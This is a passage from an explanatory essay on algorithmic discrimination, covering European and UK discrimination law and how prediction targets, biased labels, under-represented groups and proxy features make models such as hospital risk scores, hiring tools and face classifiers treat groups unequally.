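Under the necessity requirement, an employer that uses a model should adopt a less biased system if one is equally accurate and reasonably available. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law* stresses that the alternatives a company may have to consider include giving up automated decisions altogether.

Hacker doubts that this will happen often, because an accurate model will probably outperform human judgement. He also argues that using a biased model is proportionate if it is the least biased one available and significantly less biased than human decisions. Kelly-Lyth thinks a court would probably agree, but notes that the employer has other options, such as training its managers or giving their ratings less weight. A justification can stop being valid when a better option becomes available.

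If Hacker is right, European law lets companies defend most models that are accurate, which is the same weakness that Barocas and Selbst identified in the American business necessity defence. This is one reason some scholars want courts to treat more of these cases as direct discrimination.

### Is a biased model directly discriminatory?

Accuracy is generally no defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums if reliable statistics supported the difference. The Court held that an exemption with no time limit was incompatible with equal treatment, even though sex helps to predict claims. The remaining exceptions are narrow and include genuine occupational requirements and some distinctions based on age. UK law, for example, lets financial firms use age in pricing risk.

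After *Test-Achats*, the European Commission advised insurers that they could still use features correlated with sex, such as a car's engine size, if these were risk factors in their own right. Most lawyers have assumed that biased models likewise do not discriminate directly, because developers usually leave out the protected characteristic itself. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) dispute this in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, arguing that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination, since the legal test is the reason for the treatment, not anyone's intent.

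Courts regard some criteria as inseparable from a protected characteristic, and using one can be direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man aged 61 had to pay when a woman of the same age did not. The House of Lords found direct discrimination, although the council had no wish to disadvantage men. By the same reasoning, a hiring model would discriminate directly if it gave lower scores to applicants from a girls' school. Amazon's experimental recruitment model reportedly penalised CVs that mentioned all-women's colleges, though Amazon said it never used the model.

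Courts disagree about how close the link between a criterion and a protected characteristic must be for direct discrimination. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain that UK courts require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. The Court of Justice is sometimes less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political symbols could be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such symbols for political reasons. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it held that extra identity checks on people born outside the EU were not discrimination based on ethnic origin, because country of birth does not determine ethnicity.

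Features that are harmless separately can also reveal a protected characteristic when a model combines them. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys and later admitted girls. Attendance alone does not reveal a person's sex, but attendance together with an age above a certain limit does. They therefore propose asking whether the features a model uses are inseparable from a protected characteristic, and whether those features significantly influenced the result.

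Standard measures of association can miss such a link. In a well-known dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, virtually everyone in the category "husband" is male and virtually everyone in the category "wife" is female. Yet on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), one measure gives only 0.271 for sex and a person's relationship to the householder, because the other categories reveal less about a person's sex and pull the average down.

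A manager who unconsciously marks women down discriminates directly under UK law. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that the law should treat a model the same way if it learned the preference from that manager's past decisions. In an early example from the 1980s, an employee of a British medical school wrote a program to imitate its admissions staff and gave applicants negative weightings for being female or non-Caucasian. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). It would be strange if the school could have escaped that conclusion by training a model that found features with the same effect.

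There are also good reasons to treat many of these cases as indirect discrimination. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that direct discrimination requires the decision-maker to regard a person's protected characteristic as a reason for treating that person badly. They were not writing about algorithms, but on their account an employer would not be discriminating directly if it never considered sex and did not know that its model tracked sex. Their account is harder to reconcile with *James v Eastleigh*, in which the council did not regard being male as a reason to charge anyone.

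Another concern about a broad definition of direct discrimination is that almost every useful feature correlates with some protected characteristic. If correlation were enough, companies could not defend even the use of postcodes in flood insurance, and little would remain of indirect discrimination. Claimants may also find an indirect claim easier to bring, because under *Essop* they must show the disadvantage but not its cause.

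*CHEZ* offers a test between the two positions. The Court said that raising the meters would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. It pointed to the company's statements that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering. It also held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could complain of the same treatment. By that test, a lender that used postcodes because of assumptions about residents' ethnicity would be discriminating directly. If it used them only because they improved predictions, the claim would more naturally be one of indirect discrimination.

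Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth are therefore persuasive about features such as attendance at a girls' school, which case law arguably already covers. Their argument about inherited prejudice also has a sound basis, but proving such prejudice requires separating it from real differences between candidates in the old decisions. Kelly-Lyth acknowledges this difficulty with the example of a salesforce whose customers prefer to deal with men. A model that accurately predicts sales there will partly predict sex, and EU law does not accept customers' prejudices as an excuse.

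### What authorities have decided

In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against a credit company whose automated system had rejected a man's application for credit to buy building materials online. The company had not examined his income, and he had no record of missed payments. Its system awarded points according to population statistics on sex, first language, age and place of residence. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds, prohibited the practice, and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued. The case was unusually clear because the system used the protected characteristics as inputs, so there was no need to argue about proxies.

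The Dutch tax administration also used a sensitive characteristic openly, in a model that helped select childcare benefit claims for checking. The model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, so officials were more likely to scrutinise a foreign parent's claim. Its use was part of a wider scandal over false fraud accusations, which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the processing discriminatory and therefore unlawful under data protection law, relying on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

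Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues point out that the case looks like direct discrimination, but the authority analysed it as indirect. The authority reasoned that eligibility depended on lawful residence as well as nationality, so the administration could have used a criterion that took residence into account. That is a good reason to call the model unnecessary, but it does not explain why treating people differently by nationality was indirect discrimination.

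In December 2020, a court in Bologna applied the test for indirect discrimination to the system that the food delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. Riders with higher rankings could book shifts earlier. Riders lost points if they missed a booked session or cancelled at short notice, whatever their reason. Trade unions argued that this penalised riders who went on strike. The court found indirect discrimination based on personal beliefs, which it took to include union activity, and ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000.

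The company was technically able to treat absences differently depending on the reason. *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of the ranking algorithm, reports that the company already made exceptions for accidents at work and failures of its own platform, using a simulation to avoid deducting points. The court concluded that ignoring other reasons for absence was a deliberate design choice. Under the justification test, the exceptions were evidence that a less discriminatory system was available.

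Two decisions in 2025 concerned how Facebook chooses who sees job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements for real jobs in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men received 90.9% of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women received 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher. On 18 February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated indirectly on the basis of sex. Meta acknowledged that data on gender could form part of the algorithm and failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination. According to Dotto's CNN report *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the Institute said that Meta should have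 monitored and adjusted the system.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October, in a case that Global Witness brought with two women's organisations. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta disputes the decision. Neither the Dutch nor the French body can compel Meta to comply, so campaigners would need a court order to force a change.

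HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the French finding that the system treats users "differently because of their gender" and that this is indirect discrimination. The quoted wording is close to the definition of direct discrimination. If Meta's system did use gender as an input and this affected who saw an advertisement, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth would have a strong argument that Meta discriminated directly. The authorities did not need to go that far to find a violation, but calling the discrimination indirect left Meta free to offer a justification.

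### Combinations of traits

European law poorly protects people who face a disadvantage only because they have a combination of two protected characteristics. In *Parris* (2016), a gay lecturer in Ireland could not obtain a survivor's pension for his partner because the scheme required members to marry or enter a civil partnership before they turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until he was over 60. The Court of Justice found no discrimination based on either sexual orientation or age, and held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone.

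In a hypothetical example, 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for a job. A model selects 50 people from each of the first three groups and 34 Black women. The selection rate is 42% for women and 50% for men, and 42% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants. Both gaps of 8 percentage points are smaller than the one the Court found unconvincing in *Seymour-Smith*. But the selection rate for Black women is 16 points lower than for each of the other groups, and a court that examined sex and race separately could miss this.

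The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026, expressly covers discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, but only in pay. The UK's Equality Act includes a provision on combined discrimination, but no government brought it into force for more than a decade.

### Groups that no list names

Models can also sort people into groups that match no protected characteristic. Dutch insurers charged some drivers more because their house number included a letter, as in 4A. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that finds a higher risk of unpaid bills among people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987. The company demands a deposit of €1,000 from all of them, although 95% will never miss a payment. If being in the group does not correlate with ethnicity,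 sex or any other protected characteristic, these customers have no claim under the EU directives.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that such treatment might still be unfair because it can make poorer people pay more, depend on facts that seem irrelevant, or be wrong about the individual. They also caution that invented groups often overlap with protected ones. In many countries, for example, a pricing model that burdens the poor will also burden ethnic minorities, who could then claim indirect discrimination.

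Whether a law covers the remaining cases depends on how it lists its grounds. The directives and the Equality Act have closed lists. A fully open system, such as the EU Charter's general guarantee of equality, has no list and requires a justification for any unequal treatment. Hybrid systems name the main grounds and leave room for others, as the European Convention does by ending its list with "other status". In *Clift v United Kingdom* (2010), the Strasbourg court applied those words to a prisoner whom the parole rules treated differently because of the length of his sentence.

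Closed lists make the law more predictable. A developer knows which groups to test for, and a company does not have to defend every distinction its model makes. But courts cannot easily respond to new forms of unfairness. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the Court of Justice refused to add obesity to the grounds in the employment directive, although it accepted that obesity can sometimes amount to a disability.

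Finland's statute applies to private companies, and its hybrid list of protected grounds ends with "other personal characteristics". This helped the man who was refused credit, because the EU directives would have covered only the points he lost for being male. But an open-ended list does not guarantee strong protection, because the Strasbourg court generally accepts weaker justifications for distinctions outside the traditional grounds. An insurer might therefore easily defend its use of house numbers.

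In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter proposed a way for discrimination law to cover groups that algorithms create. Her examples include dog owners, "sad teens" and groups defined by patterns in electronic signals that no person would recognise. Unlike the groups that discrimination law has traditionally protected, most of these have no shared history of oppression. But people cannot leave a group if they do not know that it exists or what put them in it. Wachter argues that membership therefore works like an unchangeable trait and limits people's control over their lives, so it deserves protection.

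One difficulty with the proposal is its breadth. Most machine-learning models sort people in ways they cannot see, so protecting every such group would require a justification for nearly every automated decision. A second difficulty is that an invented group may exist in only one company's model and disappear when the company retrains it, whereas race and sex affect how people are treated throughout their lives. This second objection is weaker if many employers buy the same screening system, because an applicant it scores badly may then be rejected by all of them.

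Legislators could also leave the list of protected grounds unchanged and regulate the decisions directly. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) recognised that invented groups could escape discrimination law, but recommended considering separate rules for each sector because the values at stake differ. For instance, a legislator could prohibit insurers from using house numbers without deciding whether people who live at number 4A are a protected group.

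## How do the prediction target and the training data cause unequal outcomes?

A developer without prejudice can still build a discriminatory model by training it on records that favour one group. The prediction target may be a poor substitute for what the decision-maker cares about, or the labels may repeat earlier discrimination. The data may also include very few cases from some groups, and some variables may describe one group less accurately than another. Developers often respond to a biased model by collecting more cases, which fixes only some of these problems.

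### When the target is a poor substitute

Organisations tend to predict what they already record. An employer that wants good workers may predict who is rarely late, because it has the timesheets. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if people with an immigrant background live further from their jobs on average, and so arrive late more often, this target puts them at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

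The best-documented case of a bad target comes from American hospitals, which run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of nurses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, with access to its scores, inputs and target, and to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software did not use race, and the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile.

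At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same healthcare costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the average annual cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

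Both results follow from the target, which was the patient's total medical cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic, the demands of work and childcare, and lower trust in the health system. If a Black patient and a white patient have the same predicted cost, the Black patient will therefore usually be sicker. In symbols, with E for the average:

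E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, white]

E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, white]

A developer who compared the scores with the target would have checked only the first line and found almost nothing wrong. To measure the error's effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

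They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
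| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the features and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, so it does not show how many more patients received care. The new target may still understate need, because a condition enters the records only if a doctor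 diagnoses it.

The bias was still there in the national data, which contained about 75 times as many patients as the hospital's, because adding patients cannot correct a target that measures the wrong thing.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validation study, because its target, cost, is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. A court that treated accuracy as a sufficient defence would therefore have accepted the model. It would have found the bias only by asking whether the target meant the same thing for both groups.

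### When the labels repeat past discrimination

The hospital's cost records were accurate, but labels that record a person's judgement can themselves be wrong. This happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, whose program, mentioned earlier, imitated its admissions staff. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes the case (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). Dr Franglen wrote the program to save work and make selection more consistent. By 1979 its scores had a correlation of 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 the school was using it for all initial selection.

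The application form had no question about race, so the program used surnames and places of birth instead. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Of about 2,000 applicants a year, as many as 60 may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986.

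Franglen wrote the rules by hand, but the target was the panel's judgement, as it would be for a machine-learning model trained on old admissions files. The high correlation therefore concealed the problem, because whenever the panel had marked a woman down for her sex, the program matched the panel more closely by doing the same. Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program had added no bias of its own and had only reproduced what the school's selection process already contained. They also noted that St George's admitted a larger proportion of ethnic minority students than most other London medical schools. Its panel may have been no more prejudiced than the others, but the program had turned the panel's habits into rules that investigators could read.

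The hypothetical hiring example shows why fitting such labels perfectly does not help. Suppose the employer has records of 1,000 past workers from each group, and that 500 in group A and 200 in group B were qualified. Supervisors recognised all 500 in group A but only 120 of the 200 in group B, overlooking 40% of them. Suppose also that 100 workers from group B had the same education and experience, and 80 of them were qualified. If supervisors overlooked 40% of those 80, only 48 would be labelled qualified, and a model that fitted the labels perfectly would put the share of qualified workers at 48% instead of 80%.

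A model that fits these labels perfectly gives new group B applicants with that background a score of 0.48, when the correct score is 0.80. If the threshold is 0.5, the employer rejects them all. Group A applicants with the same background and the same true rate score 0.80, and the employer accepts them. A hold-out test does not detect the error, because the held-out labels have the same 48% rate for these group B applicants.

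The example assumes that the model can tell the groups apart, either directly or through proxies. If it cannot, it gives everyone with that background the same score. With 100 workers from each group, the labels mark 80 + 48 = 128 of the 200 as qualified, so the score is 0.64. The supervisors' prejudice then lowers the scores of some people in group A too, and it lowers scores most for people whose backgrounds are common in group B.

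Adding records of another million workers rated by the same supervisors would only make the estimate of 0.48 more precise. The employer needs labels that the prejudice did not affect, such as grades given to work samples by people who do not know who produced them.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a more famous example, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using about 50,000 terms from CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The system rated candidates from one to five stars.

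By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system for rating CVs was not neutral between men and women for technical jobs. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". The team working on it removed the effect of particular terms but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It denied ever using the tool to evaluate candidates but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

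Dastin does not report which label the models predicted. If they predicted whether Amazon had hired the person, they may have copied recruiters' prejudices. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that a tool that searches for CVs resembling those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. This explanation does not depend on biased recruiters. The system also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, which suggests that its data had other serious faults. The case is therefore good evidence that old CVs can produce a biased model, but it does not show that biased labels were the reason.

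### When a group is rare in the data

Training minimises the total error, so a small group has little influence on the model. If 95% of the examples come from group A and 5% from group B, reducing group A's average error by one point lowers the total as much as reducing group B's by 19 points. This harms group B only if the features relate to the outcome differently in the two groups. Otherwise, a model that works for group A will also work for group B.

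*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known study of this problem. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. In the two public photograph collections the researchers examined, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so they assembled a new collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. The table gives the error rates from April and May 2017.

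| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. A buyer who saw only the overall figures might have thought all three products worked reasonably well for everyone.

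Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked only at South Africa, where every one of Microsoft's errors was on a darker-skinned woman. They checked South Africa separately because its portraits were of consistent quality and included people of many skin types, whereas across the full set the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few darker-skinned women, but the companies had not disclosed what data they used. Skin colour alone cannot explain the gap, because Face++ made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

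*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study in which Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had updated their products and substantially narrowed the differences in error rates, especially for darker-skinned women. The follow-up shows that the original error rates were avoidable, but it does not show that extra training data reduced them.

Gender classifiers still make more errors for some groups than for others. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on faces produced by image generators and found that they misclassified women more often than men, even when the faces were neutral. On faces from one generator, the classifier InsightFace correctly identified the gender of 84.8% of "happy" women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. The rates may be different for photographs of real people. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*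 (2025) found that two commercial systems were about 7% and 4% less accurate at recognising the gender of people with Down syndrome than of a control group.

The gap that researchers find can depend on how finely they group people. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) compared the accuracy of medical image classifiers across skin tones. For one model, the gap was 8.1 percentage points with three groups and 11.2 points with six. A broad category can hide a small group with poor results, so a developer may not know whose data is missing.

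Adding photographs to the training data cannot help people whose gender is not among the labels. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which commercial gender classification services performed worse on transgender people and were wrong about every non-binary person, because they could only answer male or female.

Face matching is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false match could lead the police to the wrong suspect. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With high-quality photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe.

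Training data probably explains part of this gap. NIST found that several algorithms developed in China had low rates of false matches for East Asian faces, and their developers had probably used more East Asian photographs. Accuracy does not require such a gap. When NIST searched an FBI database of 1.6 million police photographs, the algorithms that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate.

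Face recognition had become much more accurate overall by 2026, but large differences in error rates between groups remained. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), gives results for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. When the algorithm compared photographs of two different men born in Poland, it wrongly declared a match about once in 24,000 comparisons. For two men born in Ghana, the rate was about once in 1,550, or 15 times as high. Other algorithms have different rates, so an agency needs results for the one it intends to use.

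A group can also appear too often in the data. If the police concentrate on certain ethnic groups or neighbourhoods, their records will over-represent the people in them, and Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that a model trained on those records will overestimate how likely these people are to commit crime. To correct the estimate, a developer would need data that does not depend on where the police look, such as surveys of crime victims, rather than more of the same records.

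### When features describe a group less accurately

A model can also disadvantage a group that is well represented and has correct labels, if the features are less informative about its members. Suppose the only feature in the hiring example is whether an applicant has a good reference, and 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones have one. In group B, 180 qualified and 80 unqualified applicants then have a good reference. Each of them scores 180 / 260 = 0.69, so an employer with a threshold of one half selects all 260.

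Now suppose that references are less reliable for group B, perhaps because its members have had shorter jobs and their former managers barely knew them. Only 70% of the qualified applicants (140 people) have a good reference, and so do 30% of the unqualified ones (240 people). The score for a good reference falls to 140 / 380 = 0.37, so the employer selects nobody from group B, not even its 200 qualified applicants, although the score is still correct on average. Equally unreliable references would do less harm to group A, where half the applicants are qualified. Those with a good reference would score 350 / 500 = 0.70, and the employer would still select them.

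Credit files can differ in the same way. Some people have "thin" files, which contain few past loans or payments. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used American credit scores predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contained so little information. Fitting the model better to these groups would not have solved the problem. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates, but no lender has tested this in practice. Adding other borrowers' files to the training data would do little for someone with a thin file, but a lender could collect more information about that person, such as rent payments.

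Cameras are another source of unequal measurement. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, face-matching software misses more genuine matches when poor lighting leaves dark-skinned people underexposed, or when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short people. False match rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are good, and NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause. An airport may therefore be able to reduce missed matches with better lighting but need different software to reduce false ones.

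Missing training data in one system can cause measurement errors in another that uses its output, as speech recognition shows. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. On average, the systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the developers had trained the systems on too few recordings of Black speakers. If so, the developers could improve the transcripts by adding more of these recordings. An employer that used the transcripts to score job interviews could not solve the problem by adding more interviews to its own hiring data,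 because the software would make the same kinds of errors in those too.

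## Why is it not enough to remove race or sex from the data?

Neither the hospital software nor the admissions program at St George's had a record of anyone's race, so for race both satisfied "fairness through unawareness". Leaving out a protected characteristic often fails to prevent discrimination because other features carry the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an influential early paper on algorithmic fairness, calls this redundant encoding. A rule can then test for something that is equivalent in practice to membership of a group. One of the paper's examples is redlining, in which lenders refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods.

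Some of these encodings are easy to spot. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) mentions a standard method that predicts a person's race from their surname and location. It also points out that in languages with grammatical gender, the nouns and adjectives in an application can reveal the applicant's sex.

Many weak clues can also reveal a person's group when combined. Suppose that 70% of group A and 30% of group B use a certain brand of phone. Guessing people's group from their phone would be right 70% of the time. With five such features, unrelated to one another within each group, guessing "group A" for anyone who has at least three of them would be right 84% of the time. With 25 features, guessing by majority would be right 98% of the time, although no single feature is a better clue than the phone. If group membership helps to predict the label, training gives weight to each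 clue because doing so reduces the error, so the model does not need a separate step to guess the group.

### The postcode example

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. Suppose that 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the north of the city, and that within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to be qualified.

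| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900, of whom 450 qualified | 100, of whom 50 qualified |
| Group B | 100, of whom 20 qualified | 900, of whom 180 qualified |
| Both groups | 1,000, of whom 470 qualified | 1,000, of whom 230 qualified |
| Share qualified | 47% | 23% |

A model that uses only postcode gives every northerner a score of 0.47 and every southerner 0.23. With a threshold of 0.4, the employer selects all the northerners, who make up 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.11, compared with 0.4 for the original model.

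Of the 200 qualified people in group B, 180 live in the south of the city, and the employer rejects all 180. Moving out of the south would double an applicant's score without making the applicant any better at the job.

A model that openly used group membership would score everyone in group A at 0.5 and everyone in group B at 0.2, so the employer would select all of group A and nobody from group B. Deleting the group column therefore changed the selection rate from 100% to 90% for group A and from 0% to 10% for group B.

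### When is a feature a proxy?

In this example, postcode predicts qualification only because it is correlated with group membership. When the references from the previous section are equally reliable for both groups, 50% of group A and 26% of group B have a good one, so references are also correlated with group. But they still predict qualification within each group. In group A, 90% of applicants with a good reference are qualified, compared with 10% of those without one. In group B, the figures are 69% and 3%. A developer who deleted every feature correlated with group would therefore lose the references as well as the postcode.

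Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, base their definition of proxy discrimination on this difference. A neutral practice qualifies only if it disadvantages a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to BRCA tests, which detect genetic variants that raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because it signals a family history of cancer, and it would probably stop predicting them if the model controlled for genetic risk. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more, because controlling for race would not change the prediction much.

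Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a predictive characteristic and no permitted data can capture its predictive power more directly. Sometimes the characteristic itself causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. An insurer's model that lacks the genetic test result may then rely on visits to a support group's website. In other cases the real cause is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, so a model without data on driving style can improve its predictions by inferring sex from other data. Devices that record sudden braking could make that inference unnecessary.

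More data can reduce a model's reliance on proxies by supplying a direct measurement, such as an applicant's height when a job requires tall people, or increase it by supplying better proxies for a characteristic that has no such substitute. Prince and Schwarcz therefore expect little from bans on particular proxies. US law forbids health insurers and employers to use family medical history as well as genetic tests, but a model could use spending habits or location data instead.

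Their claim that this is inevitable holds only if the available data contain such traces, and a court cannot use it to identify which features in a real model are proxies. Insurers' use of credit records is an example of this difficulty. These records predict claims, but poorer and minority customers tend to have worse credit, so critics call the records a proxy for income and race. Prince and Schwarcz consider this plausible, but say much of the evidence suggests that credit records instead measure how careful people are.

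### Estimating with the characteristic, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove a feature's proxy effect without giving up the feature. They treat the problem as omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a statistical model leaves out a relevant variable and gives the credit to another that correlates with it. In the postcode example, the blind model is:

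score = 0.23 + 0.24 × north

Here "north" is 1 for northerners and 0 for southerners. If the developer adds group membership, with A equal to 1 for group A and 0 for group B, the formula becomes:

score = 0.20 + 0 × north + 0.30 × A

The weight on postcode falls to zero. The earlier 0.24 was the 0.30 gap in qualification between the groups multiplied by the 0.80 difference in group A's share of applicants between the north (90%) and the south (10%).

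The developer uses the second formula to score new applicants, but replaces each person's value of A with the average for all applicants, 0.5. Everyone then scores 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.35. This is the right score for an employer that knows only postcodes and does not want to judge people by their group, because postcode gives no information about applicants beyond their likely group.

The method is more useful when the model also has a feature such as references. Suppose the employer now wants a score of at least 0.75, and good references are equally common in the north and south among equally qualified members of the same group. A blind model that uses region and references gives applicants with a good reference 0.89 in the north and 0.73 in the south, so the employer selects 450 people from group A and only 26 from group B. The developer can average the group out by scoring each applicant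 once as a member of A and once as a member of B, then taking the mean. Everyone with a good reference then scores 0.80, so the employer selects 500 people from group A and 260 from group B. The ratio of the selection rates rises from 0.06 to 0.52, while the share of selected people who are qualified falls from 89% to 83%.

Deleting postcode would have worked just as well here, because it has no predictive value within either group. Real features often do have some predictive value within groups. For example, a postcode may indicate both ethnicity and the length of the commute, and averaging keeps the information about the commute. Pope and Sydnor conclude that their method can eliminate proxy effects and still predict better than a ban on the contentious features.

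The method does not aim for equal selection rates, and the gap that comes from references remains. It also requires data on the protected characteristic, which Prince and Schwarcz say most US states forbid insurers to collect. It also raises the question of whether an employer or lender may lawfully train a model this way, because the developer uses group membership in training even though no applicant's own group affects the score.

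### Testing a model for proxies

The simplest test for proxies is to try to predict the protected characteristic from the model's inputs. If the prediction is accurate, the model could be using a proxy, but it might not be. For example, postcodes might be among the inputs but have no weight in the model.

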